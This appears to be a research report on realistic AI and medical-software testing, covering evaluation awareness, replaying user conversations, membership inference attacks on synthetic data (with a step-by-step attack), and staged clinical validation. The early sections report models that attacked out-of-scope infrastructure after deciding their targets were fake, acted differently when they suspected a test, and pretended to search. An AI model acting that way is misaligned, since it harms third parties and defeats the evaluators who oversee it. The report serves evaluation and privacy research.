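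Anthropic can't infer from these rates what the models would do to real people. In every run with severe harm, the model had said in its reasoning that at least part of the situation was fake. Mythos 5 usually treated everything as simulated, but in 24% of its harmful runs it accepted that the infrastructure was real and decided that the people were bots or actors. The models were right here, since nobody could get hurt. A model that would stop at a real target and one that would find an excuse to continue could both have acted this way.

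A good result would be ambiguous too, since a model might behave well only because it suspects a test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) states the problem formally. If a model's behaviour depends on anything that differs between tests and real use, a finite number of tests can't establish how it behaves elsewhere. A slight difference in how the prompts are written is enough, even if the model isn't sure that it is being tested.

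A more convincing simulation would help, but an AI writes the auditor's messages, and they can read that way. Only a real target is guaranteed to be realistic, and containment exists to prevent attacks on real targets. Anthropic also doesn't know how often the conditions in its scenarios, such as an impossible task with unclear permissions, occur in normal use, so it can't turn the 82% into a forecast.

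### Testing with the product's own instructions

In the Hugging Face incident, the models worked without the filters or instructions that customers' versions have. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. In experiments OpenAI calls preliminary, the rate could fall by more than a factor of 100 when the model had the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions) from a released product. In its report, OpenAI attributes the harness to ChatGPT in one place and to Codex, its coding agent, in another.

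OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The Codex prompt tells the model to stay within bounds, and the drop may just reflect the model following that instruction. The product's harness may also make the situation look more like real work. Either way, the attack rate of a stripped-down research agent is a poor estimate of how often a customer's agent will attack somebody. The improvement doesn't guarantee safety in use, because a rate 100 times lower would produce just as many attacks if customers ran 100 times as many such tasks.

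A test with the safeguards off needs stricter containment than the product does, because it runs the model in a more dangerous form. Evaluators may be able to keep some safeguards. For example, a hacking test can't keep the filters, but it may be able to keep an instruction to leave outside systems alone. Before adopting the product's prompt, an evaluator would want to check that it doesn't also reduce the number of tasks the model solves legitimately. The prompt shouldn't replace a sealed network, since AISI's agents went out of scope despite a list of permitted targets.

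### Replaying real users' conversations

Evaluators can test for everyday misbehaviour, such as lying to a user, without inventing scenarios. Williams and colleagues take a real conversation with an existing model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the model is released, they run the same checks on real traffic to test their forecasts. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

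The replayed conversations were far more realistic than ordinary tests, judging by how often the model showed evaluation awareness. Rates on three measures of this awareness were similar in real and replayed conversations, differing by at most a factor of 2.6. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being graded or overseen in 62–76% of runs in conventional alignment tests, but in only 0.12% of real conversations.

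The replays also predicted the direction of change better than OpenAI's usual test, which is made up of prompts that had caused trouble before. Among types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half between releases, the replays correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, while the usual test got 7 right. But for GPT-5.4, the replays predicted exact rates no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. In the worst forecast, using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search turned out to be 21 times as common as predicted. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product, which OpenAI may be able to fix.

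Replays are much less useful for finding rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Old conversations also can't show what people will do with abilities that earlier models lacked.

The realism comes from what users typed, which can include their illnesses, family disputes and work. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats and business accounts, and software removed account details and identifying information before the tests. They published only totals and statistical comparisons. These protections reduce realism as well as risk, because the forecasts are less informative about the kinds of use the team excluded.

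Replaying user conversations still exposes some private information. As with Anthropic's red-team conversations, automatic removal can miss identifying details, and the people a user writes about never agreed to have their information used. Each replay also creates another transcript containing the user's words, which OpenAI has to protect. Evaluators could use synthetic conversations instead, but these have their own privacy problems.

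Another option is to use conversations that are already public. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors had agreed to publication. Across three models, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. An outside evaluator without access to private data could still learn something useful from the WildChat forecasts. Part of the gap may come from WildChat's age, in which case a newer public collection would narrow it.

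Agents are harder to replay because their commands affect files and services outside the conversation. Testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the leaks the test was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the systems' replies, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex. They gave the imitating model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past replies and read-only access to network services.

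A separate judge model then saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. The simulation fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, when the judge did no better than guessing. A more capable judge might still notice a difference. The unreleased model can't damage anything in such a test. But the imitator needs private code and records to be convincing, so the evaluator has to stop these from leaking through the transcripts.

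Developers can also build tests from failures they have seen. OpenAI did this after it paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks, and reports that improving the model's results on those tests made it behave more safely once deployed. Building tests this way takes far fewer private records than replaying a million conversations, and staff could check each record by hand. But the tests only cover kinds of failure that somebody has already noticed.

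## Attacks on synthetic data: how much privacy it gives

Evaluators who don't want to use real patient or customer records in a test can generate synthetic ones from them. A program learns the statistical patterns in the real records and produces artificial records with the same patterns. Researchers who attacked synthetic datasets found that most people in the original records were well protected. But a minority, often people with something unusual about them, had little or no protection, even though no artificial record corresponds to a particular real person.

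### How real people leave traces in artificial records

The simplest generators count how often each value occurs in each column of a table, then fill every column of an artificial record at random in the same proportions. This keeps the share of diabetics right but loses the connection between diabetes and age. A Bayesian network keeps some of these connections by recording how one column depends on another. Neural networks can capture more complicated patterns. In one design, a network produces records and a second network is trained to tell them from real ones. Diffusion models start with random noise and refine it into a record in many small steps.

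A developer can produce synthetic text by fine-tuning a language model on private documents and then asking it for new ones of the same kind. Many generators of health records now work in a similar way, treating a patient's history as a sequence of events and predicting each event from the earlier ones (Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal, 2026, *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*).

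If only one person in the data shows a certain pattern, a generator that reproduces the pattern reveals that the person was in the data. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case from Adult, a set of 1994 US census records in which only one person had "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. The researchers trained a neural generator on data with and without this person. The value appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets when the person was included and in none when they were left out, so anyone who saw it in a synthetic dataset could infer that this person's record was in the original. The synthetic records that contained the value were not the ones most similar to the real record.

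### A membership inference attack, step by step

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, designed a membership inference attack that works against any generator. The attacker has the published synthetic dataset and the record of one person, the target, and wants to know whether the target was in the original data. The attacker also knows which generator the publisher used and has other records from a similar population. The attack has five steps:

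1. Draw several samples from the other records and train a copy of the generator on each.
2. Add the target's record to each sample and train the copies again.
3. Produce synthetic datasets from every copy and label each one "with target" or "without target".
4. Reduce each dataset to a list of numbers, such as averages or correlations, and train a classifier to predict the label from them.
5. Apply the classifier to the published dataset.

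Researchers run such attacks on data for which they know the right answers. A true positive is a person whom the attack correctly flags as being in the data, and a false positive is someone it flags wrongly. Suppose a hospital has generated synthetic records from 500 patients, and two attackers each test those patients and 500 other people:

| | Patients flagged (true positives) | Others flagged (false positives) | Correct guesses overall | Share of flagged people who were in the data |
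|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 60% | 60% |
| Attack B | 100 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 60% | 100% |

Both attacks are right 60% of the time. Attack A is only slightly better than guessing for any one person, while attack B misses most of the patients in the data but is right about everyone it flags. Average accuracy doesn't show this difference, so researchers prefer to report an attack's true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate.

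False positives matter even more when few of the people an attacker tests are in the data. If the attacker tests a city of 100,000 people that includes the 500 patients, attack A flags 300 patients and about 39,800 others, so fewer than 1% of the people it flags are patients. Attack B could also do worse than in the table. It had no false positives among 500 people, but its true false positive rate could still be about 0.6%, which would mean roughly 600 false positives in the city.

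Many papers also report the AUC, the chance that an attack gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the target's data than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Like accuracy, an AUC calculated over many people can be low even when a few of them are badly exposed.

### Unusual people have the least protection

Stadler and colleagues tested their attack on three generators, using samples of 1,000 records from the Adult dataset and a dataset of Texas hospital stays. From each dataset they chose five people at random and five with rare or extreme values, such as very high hospital bills. They then measured how much protection each person gained, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), when the publisher released synthetic records instead of the real ones.

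The people chosen at random scored close to 1. Under one version of the attack, four of the five unusual hospital patients averaged below 0.8 with every generator, and one scored below 0.005 with the neural generator. Publishing the synthetic data exposed that patient about as much as publishing the real records would have.

It was also hard to predict who would be exposed, because that depended on both the generator and the statistics the attacker used. With the simplest generator, the lowest score on Adult was 0.64 when the attacker used averages and similar summaries. When the attacker used correlations between columns, the lowest score was below 0.32 and belonged to a different person, even though this generator fills in each column separately. A publisher who has tested one attack therefore can't assume another will fail.

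Ten people per dataset is a small sample. Yao and colleagues attacked synthetic versions of 1,000 records from the Adult dataset and measured the risk to every person in those records. The attack reached an AUC of at least 0.8 for 54 people and at least 0.6 for 200. Many of the exposed people were not among the 100 that a standard rule had picked as the most vulnerable. Removing the obviously unusual people from a dataset would therefore leave others at risk.

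Models trained on medical data for other purposes show a similar pattern. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) found that attacks on such models succeeded disproportionately often against patients from underrepresented groups and that larger models exposed more patients.

### Why distance checks miss these leaks

A full attack takes a lot of computation. Yao and colleagues trained 1,000 generators to build the attack on each person and another 1,000 to evaluate it. Many companies and researchers use a check that needs less computation, called distance to closest record. It measures how far each synthetic record is from the most similar real record in the training data, then does the same for a set of real records that were left out of training. The dataset passes if the synthetic records are no closer to the training data than the left-out records are.

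Yao and colleagues generated more than 10,000 synthetic datasets from nine combinations of data and generator. In seven combinations, every dataset passed this check and two related ones. Yet in most of the nine, the attacks exposed a significant share of the people tested. In one combination, 12% of the datasets failed at least one check, but the attack worked just as well when the researchers kept only those that passed. The check can miss the risk to people like the one from the Netherlands because it combines the differences across all 15 columns, so one rare value hardly changes the distance.

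The check can miss leaks when there are no exact matches, and it can also raise false alarms. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that when many people are alike, a synthetic record can be very close to a real one without depending on it. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports that nine synthetic records exactly matched, by coincidence, real records that the generator had never seen. None matched the 9,000 records it had trained on, and membership inference did no better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.498.

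### What attackers gain from having the generator

The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, ran a competition called MIDST to find out how well diffusion models protect the people in their training data. Shafieinejad, He and colleagues (2026), in *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025*, describe the results. The 71 participants attacked models that the organisers had each trained on 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank. A participant's score was the share of training records the attack identified while wrongly flagging at most 10% of the others, so guessing would score 10%. The winning scores were:

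| What the attacker had | One table | Several linked tables |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data and the generator | 46% | 35% |
| Synthetic data only | 25% | 23% |

A score of 25% is modest. If half of the candidates were in the training data, about 71% of the people the attack flagged would be correct matches, but that share would fall to about 2.5% if only one in a hundred candidates were in the data.

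However, some records are much easier to identify than this average suggests. Yao and colleagues ran the winning team's attack on two diffusion models, whose 20 synthetic datasets had all passed the distance check. They set a stricter limit of no false positives among the 200 unused records they tested for each trained generator. With access to the generator, the attack identified more than 20% of the training records for all ten datasets from one model and more than half of those from the other. Using only the synthetic data, it still identified more than 5% in most cases.

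A hospital that wants to share synthetic records can therefore reduce the risk considerably by keeping the generator to itself. The risk from links between tables, such as those for patients, visits and prescriptions, is less clear. The extra tables should give an attacker more clues, but participants in MIDST did no better with them. *Finding Connections* (2026), which proposes an attack designed for linked tables, reports that other early attacks also failed to exploit the links. These earlier failures are weak evidence of safety, because few researchers had tried.

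### Synthetic text can leak without copying

*The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz et al., 2025) tested whether synthetic text reveals what the language model that wrote it was trained on. The researchers planted about 500 texts in a training set of film reviews or news articles, repeating each 12 times, and kept about 500 similar texts out. They fine-tuned a model on this set and had it write as many synthetic reviews or articles as there were real ones. The attacker saw only this output and had to work out which texts the researchers had planted.

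The best attack on the synthetic text counted how often pairs of neighbouring words occurred and compared the counts with output from other models. For planted texts that resembled the real ones, it reached an AUC of 0.74 on reviews and 0.68 on news. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it found 10.4% of the planted reviews and 5.0% of the planted articles. An attacker who could query the fine-tuned model directly reached an AUC of 0.91 on reviews and 0.99 on news. In a related comparison, a planted text had to occur 8 to 16 times as often to be as exposed through synthetic text alone as it was through the model.

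Someone reading the synthetic text for copied passages would probably have missed these leaks. Even for the planted text that the attack identified most confidently, the longest passage shared with any synthetic text was 52 of 296 characters.

The most exposed texts tended to have an ordinary beginning and an unusual ending. A doctor's letter can have the same structure, with a standard opening followed by details that fit only one patient. The model memorised the strangest texts best, but they were less exposed because it rarely reproduced anything like them when it wrote ordinary reviews. For the most extreme ones, the attack performed close to chance.

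These experiments were meant as a worst case. The attacker knew all the real training texts, and few documents occur 12 times in a dataset. But some repetition is realistic, because a hospital may hold dozens of letters about one patient that repeat the same diagnosis and history.

### Checking one patient at a time

Stibbe and colleagues compared the privacy tests behind four prominent generators of health records. All four generators had published results for "membership inference", but those results can't be used to rank them because the tests represented patients differently, used different attacks and reported different measures. The tests also summarised the risk in a single figure for all patients.

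As an alternative, Stibbe and colleagues propose adding a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record before training. Nobody can predict the label from the patient's medical history, so a generator that consistently assigns the right labels must have memorised something about individual patients. They tried this on a model deliberately overtrained on 1,000 hospital patients. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference for the right label, the model averaged 0.97 for those patients and almost exactly 0 for 28,560 others. Given enough of a training patient's history, it also reproduced the next stretch of events almost perfectly.

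This shows that the check can detect memorisation, but ordinary generators may not memorise as much. The researchers designed the model to train on data from about 230,000 patients but have not yet reported results at that scale.

### What differential privacy costs

A generator can use differential privacy to limit how much any one person's record affects its output. Stadler and colleagues measured the cost by training a program to predict hospital patients' risk of dying, in five categories, and testing it on real patients from the following year:

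| Data used to train the predictor | 1,000 patients | 5,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Synthetic records | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Synthetic records with differential privacy (ε = 10) | 62.0% | 68.4% |

With 1,000 patients, differential privacy reduced accuracy by six points more than synthetic data alone. With 5,000 patients, the extra loss was only half a point, because each person has less influence on a larger dataset.

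An ε of 10 is a very weak guarantee in theory, but it protected patients better in these attacks than the theory requires. The least protected patient in one comparison scored 0.77 at ε = 10 and 0.97 at ε = 1. Stronger privacy settings distorted even simple counts. Synthetic data overstated the share of patients in one risk category by 3 percentage points at ε = 10 and by up to 15.3 points at ε = 0.1.

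Averages lost much more accuracy. A generator needs the lowest and highest possible value in each column, and if it takes these from the private data, one enormous hospital bill can identify the patient. Stadler and colleagues therefore took the ranges from a different year's patients. The average charge for accommodation was about $10,000 in the real data, but the synthetic average was wrong by $621,000 at ε = 10. Taking the ranges from the private data reduced the error to $34,000, but three of the five unusual patients then had a protection score of at most 0.35, whatever the value of ε.

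Two published programs had made this mistake. At ε = 0.1, the mathematical guarantee was a protection score of at least 0.89, but two of the five unusual hospital patients scored below 0.1. Most scores rose to the guaranteed level after the researchers corrected the programs. A publisher who relies on a stated ε therefore also has to check that the guarantee covers every way the software reads the private data.

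Synthetic data loses rare patterns first. Including one unusual patient raised the chance of a correct prediction for a similar patient by 19 percentage points in the real data, but by only 2 points in synthetic data with ε = 1. No better algorithm can avoid this entirely, because limiting each record's influence weakens any pattern that comes from a single record.

The same rare cases are often the most useful in a test. The hospital in the earlier example wants to know whether its agent will send a letter to the wrong person, and ordinary patients with complete records are unlikely to cause that mistake. Differential privacy may preserve a complication that hundreds of patients share, such as having two addresses on file, but it would probably remove one that has happened only once.

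### The case for accepting the risk

Researchers who support synthetic health data often measure a different harm. El Emam, Mosquera and Bass (2020), in *Evaluating Identity Disclosure Risk in Fully Synthetic Health Data*, count a disclosure as meaningful only if an attacker can match a synthetic record to a real person and learn something new about that person. They developed this measure for data such as Washington State hospital discharge records and Canadian COVID-19 cases.

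By this standard, the person from the Netherlands may not have suffered a meaningful disclosure. To use the clue, an attacker must already know the person's native country, and then learns only that the person was in a census sample. If the data came from a psychiatric clinic, the same inference would reveal that the person had been a patient there. How much membership inference matters therefore depends on what being in the dataset reveals about someone.

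Some measurements of membership risk are also very low. *A comparison of synthetic data generation and federated analysis* reports a score of 0.001 for a synthetic version of a Canadian health survey, so an attacker could hardly predict who had taken part. But this score is for the whole dataset, and a dataset that scores this well could still expose a few people, like the 54 in 1,000 whom Yao and colleagues found in theirs. The score is good evidence of low risk for typical participants but not for the most unusual ones.

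The two sides also assume different attackers. Membership inference usually gives the attacker the target's complete record and plenty of similar data, which few real attackers have. Meeus and colleagues defend this approach, arguing that data that withstand membership inference also withstand worse attacks, such as reconstructing a record. A strong attack that fails is therefore better evidence that the data are safe than a successful one is that they are at risk in practice.

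Stibbe and colleagues cite a consensus framework, which El Emam helped write, that also rejects measuring identity disclosure by the similarity between records alone.

### Invented, generated and redacted records in AI tests

An evaluator can avoid most of these attacks by inventing records from scratch. Synthea, for example, simulates patients and their medical histories without using any hospital's private files. If a language model invents the patients instead, it may repeat something from its own training data, but it can't reveal hospital records it has never seen. However, invented records contain only the difficulties that somebody thought to include.

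Redacted records keep the real difficulties, but also most of what makes a person recognisable. In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) measured how much redaction helps when a developer trains a model on the records. They added 100 invented patients, each taking a drug with a made-up name, to 5,000 Synthea records. They prepared the data in several ways, fine-tuned models on each version and measured how readily the models produced the made-up drug names.

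Redaction software replaced identifiers such as names and addresses but left the drugs, which are not identifiers. Models trained on the redacted records generally leaked the drugs about as easily as models trained on the unredacted ones. Training with differential privacy at ε = 8 protected the records much better, but the models learned less about medical records. Having GPT-5.5 rewrite each record and replace any detail rare enough to identify the patient gave the best balance between privacy and learning. This method has no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and most of the researchers work at OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5.

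Rewriting can also remove what a test is supposed to measure. In one of their examples, the rewritten record listed imatinib, an established cancer drug, where the original had a made-up drug. An evaluator could no longer use that record to test how an agent handles an unfamiliar drug. Redaction that replaces every name with the same placeholder has a similar effect, because evaluators can no longer test whether an agent confuses two patients who share a name.

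The three kinds of data also leak differently through transcripts. A single transcript of a test on redacted records can expose a patient, because anyone who knows who takes the rare drug can recognise that person. A transcript of a test on synthetic records shows only a few artificial patients, while the attacks described above use a whole dataset. Meeus and colleagues found that their best attack improved as they gave it more synthetic text. An evaluator who generates new records for every run and publishes all the transcripts would therefore keep giving attackers more data, whereas reusing one fixed set would not.

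The hospital could also study its own past mistakes and invent patient records that would trigger the same mistakes. If letters went to the wrong person because two patients had the same name, the test needs two invented patients who share a made-up name, and nothing else from the real records has to leave the hospital. This works less well for a mistake that depended on an unusual combination of illnesses, because the combination may identify the patient.

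## How medical software is validated without exposing patients

Companies that make medical software also need realistic tests, but they can't try an unproven product on patients. They usually begin with tests that involve no patients and move closer to live care as evidence builds up. Regulators ask them for validation, which is evidence that a product meets its users' needs in its intended use. A dose calculator can follow its specification exactly and still fail validation, for example if it expects a child's weight in kilograms and nurses enter pounds. Machine-learning developers often use "validation" to mean adjusting a model on data set aside during development.

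### Which rules cover which software

The international standard IEC 62304 covers software that is a medical device in its own right and software built into a device, according to Jama Software's *What Is IEC 62304?*. It sets out how manufacturers should develop and maintain the software, but not how they should validate the finished device. Manufacturers assign each software system a safety class based on the worst harm it could contribute to. MathWorks' *What Is IEC 62304?* describes the same scheme:

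- Class A: no injury is possible.
- Class B: a non-serious injury is possible.
- Class C: death or serious injury is possible.

Higher classes require more work. Manufacturers have to control versions and resolve reported problems in every class, but only class C requires a documented detailed design, as IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* notes. IEC's *Amendment 1* made the classification risk-based, so manufacturers can consider protections outside the software, such as a hardware cut-off.

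A draft second edition of IEC 62304 would replace the three classes with two levels and extend the standard to healthcare software more generally, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). Software now in class B would move to the stricter level, and 8fold Governance expects this change to add a lot of documentation. The new edition was still a committee draft in 2026.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also asks for more documentation when device software could do more harm. According to IntuitionLabs, the FDA asks for either "Basic" or "Enhanced" documentation. These two levels replaced its older "levels of concern". The Enhanced level applies when a failure could kill or seriously injure someone.

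The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* covers any medical device with at least one AI-enabled software function. It recommends what evidence to submit and how to manage the device throughout its life. The draft is not in force, and an FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list, behind more urgent topics. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final but narrower, covering AI-enabled device software whose manufacturer wants the agency to approve planned changes in advance.

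None of these FDA documents applies to software that isn't part of a medical device. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats AI as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. This boundary can be unclear. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes a wellness product whose features each seemed low-risk but together made it look like a medical device to experts at a workshop. The AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which the regulator and developers try out how existing rules work for AI, rather than an isolated computer.

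### Five stages of rising realism

No single rule prescribes the whole sequence, but a cautious developer could go through these stages:

| Stage | What it can find | What it risks | What to show before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench tests on invented inputs | Coding faults and missing functions | Almost nothing | Each requirement and safety measure has passed its test |
| Historical or synthetic records | Wrong answers for particular kinds of patient | Disclosure of patients' records | Accuracy holds for other hospitals and later years |
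| Simulated use with clinicians | Confusing screens and misplaced trust | Little, if actors play the patients | Clinicians can use the product safely and catch its errors |
| Silent running beside live care | Broken data links and changes in patients or equipment | Disclosure of current patients' records | Accuracy holds on current patients, and staff know how to handle failures |
| Supervised live use | Effects on decisions and health | Harm to patients | Care is at least as good as without the product |

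*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* divides the sequence differently, proposing six stages that include a randomised trial against ordinary care and continued monitoring after release.

Bench testing depends on traceability, which means linking every requirement to its test and every identified risk to a safety measure and the test for that measure. A reviewer can then spot any safety measure that nobody has tested. Jama Software advises manufacturers to show these links when they apply to the FDA.

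Using real patient records too freely in early testing can break the law even without a hack. In 2017, the UK's data protection regulator ruled that London's Royal Free hospital trust had broken privacy law when it gave DeepMind about 1.6 million patients' records to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to kidney injury. The hospital had not properly told patients, and the regulator was not persuaded that the test needed so many records. The records did not become public, but they were shared beyond the people and systems that patients expected to hold them.

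### Artificial patients from UK medical records

In *Generating high-fidelity synthetic patient data for assessing machine learning healthcare software* (2020), Tucker, Wang and colleagues cite that case among the privacy concerns behind their work. They wanted to let companies test software on realistic patient data without receiving real records. They started with 122,328 patients from the Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), a research service that collects coded records from general practitioners. For each patient they used 23 items that help predict heart attacks and strokes, such as age, smoking and blood pressure.

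They chose a Bayesian network because experts can inspect the connections it learns. Most of the connections were already well known, such as the one between lupus and the steroids used to treat it. But the network also linked impotence to region, and it found no clear link between blood pressure and blood pressure treatment. Experts could correct the network's connections before generating any synthetic patients.

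Real records also have gaps. The cholesterol measurement was missing for 88% of patients, and whether a doctor ordered a test can be a clue to a patient's health. Tucker and colleagues therefore tried recording each gap as a value. They also tried adding six hidden variables to represent causes that the records don't contain. With the hidden variables, the artificial records matched some of the real distributions better but had far fewer gaps. Software that works on them could still fail when a real patient's results are missing.

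The artificial patients resembled the real ones closely when the researchers compared one item at a time. For yes-or-no items and other categories, statistical tests found no significant differences. The match was weaker for combinations:

| Items compared together | Combinations with no detectable difference |
|---|---|
| Two | 75% |
| Three | 67% |
| Four | 59% |

Two samples of real patients should differ detectably in only about 5% of combinations, so these results are worse than the researchers suggest when they conclude that the distances are low. However, three simple programs for predicting heart attacks and strokes performed similarly on the artificial and real data. *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort* also found only a small loss in a harder test, where a model trained entirely on artificial records predicted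 kidney disease in real patients with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.73 for one trained on real records. Artificial data can therefore be good enough to compare prediction programs and still miss the combination of details that makes one of them fail.

To check privacy, Tucker and colleagues looked for artificial records that were identical or unusually close to a real patient's. The rate of identical records was 0.008 to 0.016, or 0.8–1.6% by their formula. In each test they also found between 13 and 53 unusual artificial records that pointed to a single real patient. They considered the risk low and suggested that publishers could remove such records. However, distance-based checks can miss people whom membership inference exposes, and Tucker and colleagues recommended simulating attacks before releasing such data without access controls.

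### How the UK regulator used them

The MHRA still restricted access to its synthetic data. Its *New synthetic datasets to assist COVID-19 and cardiovascular research* announced two datasets made with this approach, which companies and researchers could apply to use for testing AI medical devices. The cardiovascular dataset has 499,344 artificial patients, and users can't see the real records behind it, according to the catalogue of HDR UK, a national health data institute. *Identifying and handling data bias within primary healthcare data* describes a method for finding bias that researchers have since tested on both datasets.

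A test does not always need data this realistic. CPRD's *Release Notes* (2022) describe a "medium-fidelity" sample that has the same tables, formats and types of value as the real database, so a developer can use it to check whether a program runs. Researchers can also write and debug code on Simulacrum, a public set of artificial English cancer records, and then send the code to be run on the real registry. *Leveraging synthetic data to facilitate research* reports that 18 projects took an average of 2.3 months from the start of coding to the release of results. The researchers never needed to hold the real records, although somebody still had to check that the results did not identify anyone.

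An expert group convened by the MHRA and the PHG Foundation later considered how much manufacturers should rely on synthetic data. In *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device*, Reich, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) report the group's view that manufacturers should generally rely on it less as the device's risk rises, and that in most cases they should not base their evidence on it alone. The group's recommendations are not official MHRA guidelines, and they mainly concern tabular data for risk prediction and decision support, not images or free text.

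The group prioritized closeness to real data over privacy measures such as differential privacy, and wanted manufacturers to protect patients by controlling who can use the synthetic data. This is sensible for testing, which needs data on rare patients that strong privacy settings would blur. But it means a hospital has to guard high-fidelity synthetic data almost as carefully as real records.

Even the realism of synthetic text is hard to measure. In an earlier phase of the AI Airlock, Philips used a language model to generate radiology reports and asked two radiologists to compare 20 of them with real ones. One said they could not tell the two apart. But the radiologists' scores showed no significant agreement, and on one question the radiologists tended to disagree, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*. An expert's opinion that a report looks real is therefore weak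 evidence that it will work as test material.

### Actors, clinicians and messy conversations

In simulated use, real clinicians try the product with invented patients. Developers can see whether doctors misunderstand a screen or accept a wrong answer, without affecting anyone's care. TORTUS, a product in the AI Airlock, listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Its maker, TORTUS AI, tested it on 493 simulated consultations and describes the tests in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026).

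Clinicians and actors recorded some of the consultations, and medical experts scripted others. The set included far too many infection cases, and the conversations were tidier than those in a real clinic, where a parent and child may talk over each other while somebody moves a chair. The company also tested whether prompts could get the product to go beyond note-taking, for example by telling it to add a likely diagnosis. A safeguard against such instructions worked well, but the simulations couldn't show how often real doctors would write them.

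### Silent trials

The usual way to test on current patients without affecting their care is a silent trial, also called shadow mode. The software receives live data, but clinicians don't see its output. *The silent trial* reports one such test of a model built to predict whether infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. The model's AUC was 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing.

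The infants' ages, the proportion with an obstruction on each side, and the image format had all changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two separate sets of silent-trial data. If they had gone straight from historical records to live use, doctors would have received useless predictions about sick infants.

A silent trial can also uncover mistakes in how developers selected historical patients. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a system for running models inside a hospital's electronic records, gives the example of developers excluding patients because of something doctors find out only later. A live model has to make predictions for those patients too, because nobody yet knows they should be left out.

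Before a product goes live, developers need to know how accurate it is and how it handles unusable inputs. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* recommends agreeing in advance who will review unusable scans and uncertain results. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds stress tests with difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that there is no formal guidance on silent trials, and that researchers use different terms and report different things. A buyer told that a product passed a silent trial would therefore still need to ask what the trial measured.

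TORTUS AI built a silent test that also limits what its own staff can see. The company runs copies of real consultations through different versions of its product and keeps only the measurements, and nobody at the company reads the clinical data. An AI model compares each note with the transcript to find statements that could influence a doctor's decision but have no support in the conversation.

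With the safeguards off, about 39% of real notes contained at least one such statement. With them on, this fell to 20%. The safeguard against invented content accounted for most of the reduction. It cut the share of affected passages from 2.9% to 1.3%, compared with a drop from 2.2% to 0.3% in the simulations. The per-note and per-passage rates are consistent, because a note with 17 passages, each with a 2.9% chance of containing an error, has about a 39% chance of containing at least one. The safeguard against improper instructions had worked in the simulations but made no significant difference in real use, because doctors hardly ever wrote such instructions.

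This design protects patients from curious staff, but patients' words still pass through the models that write and check the notes. Those systems need the same protection as the product itself. Because the company doesn't keep the notes, its staff can't verify later whether the AI checker was right, so the 39% figure depends heavily on the checker's accuracy.

### Supervised live use

A silent trial can't show what doctors will do with a product's output, so researchers compare clinicians working with and without the product, looking for changes in decisions, extra investigations and harmful errors. At this stage, a clinician usually checks the output to protect patients. For example, doctors have to review a TORTUS note before it enters a patient's record.

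This protection can weaken as the product improves. In the company's real-world tests, the product's precision score was 0.989, meaning nearly everything in the notes had support in the consultation. Experts at the MHRA's workshops warned that doctors may check less carefully when they rarely find mistakes. They suggested monitoring how long doctors spend reviewing notes and how much they edit them. A short supervised trial, run when doctors are still checking carefully, could therefore make the product look safer than it will be a year later.

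Practice also falls short of these standards. The NCHR, a US health research and advocacy group, cites a 2025 analysis that found many FDA-cleared AI devices lack strong evidence from other hospitals and patient groups.

### Keeping test data away from developers

At every stage before live use, a good result means little if the developer has already seen the test cases. Reich and colleagues ask manufacturers to show that the data for training, tuning and testing, including any synthetic data, are sufficiently independent. If a developer generates synthetic patients for both training and testing from the same real records, a model can do well by learning quirks that the two sets share.

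The strongest separation is to have someone other than the developer hold the test data. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a US collection of medical images, keeps 20% of its data inaccessible to developers. MIDRC (2023) reported that this portion contained more than 29,000 imaging studies. A sampling tool helps make the hidden portion resemble the open one.

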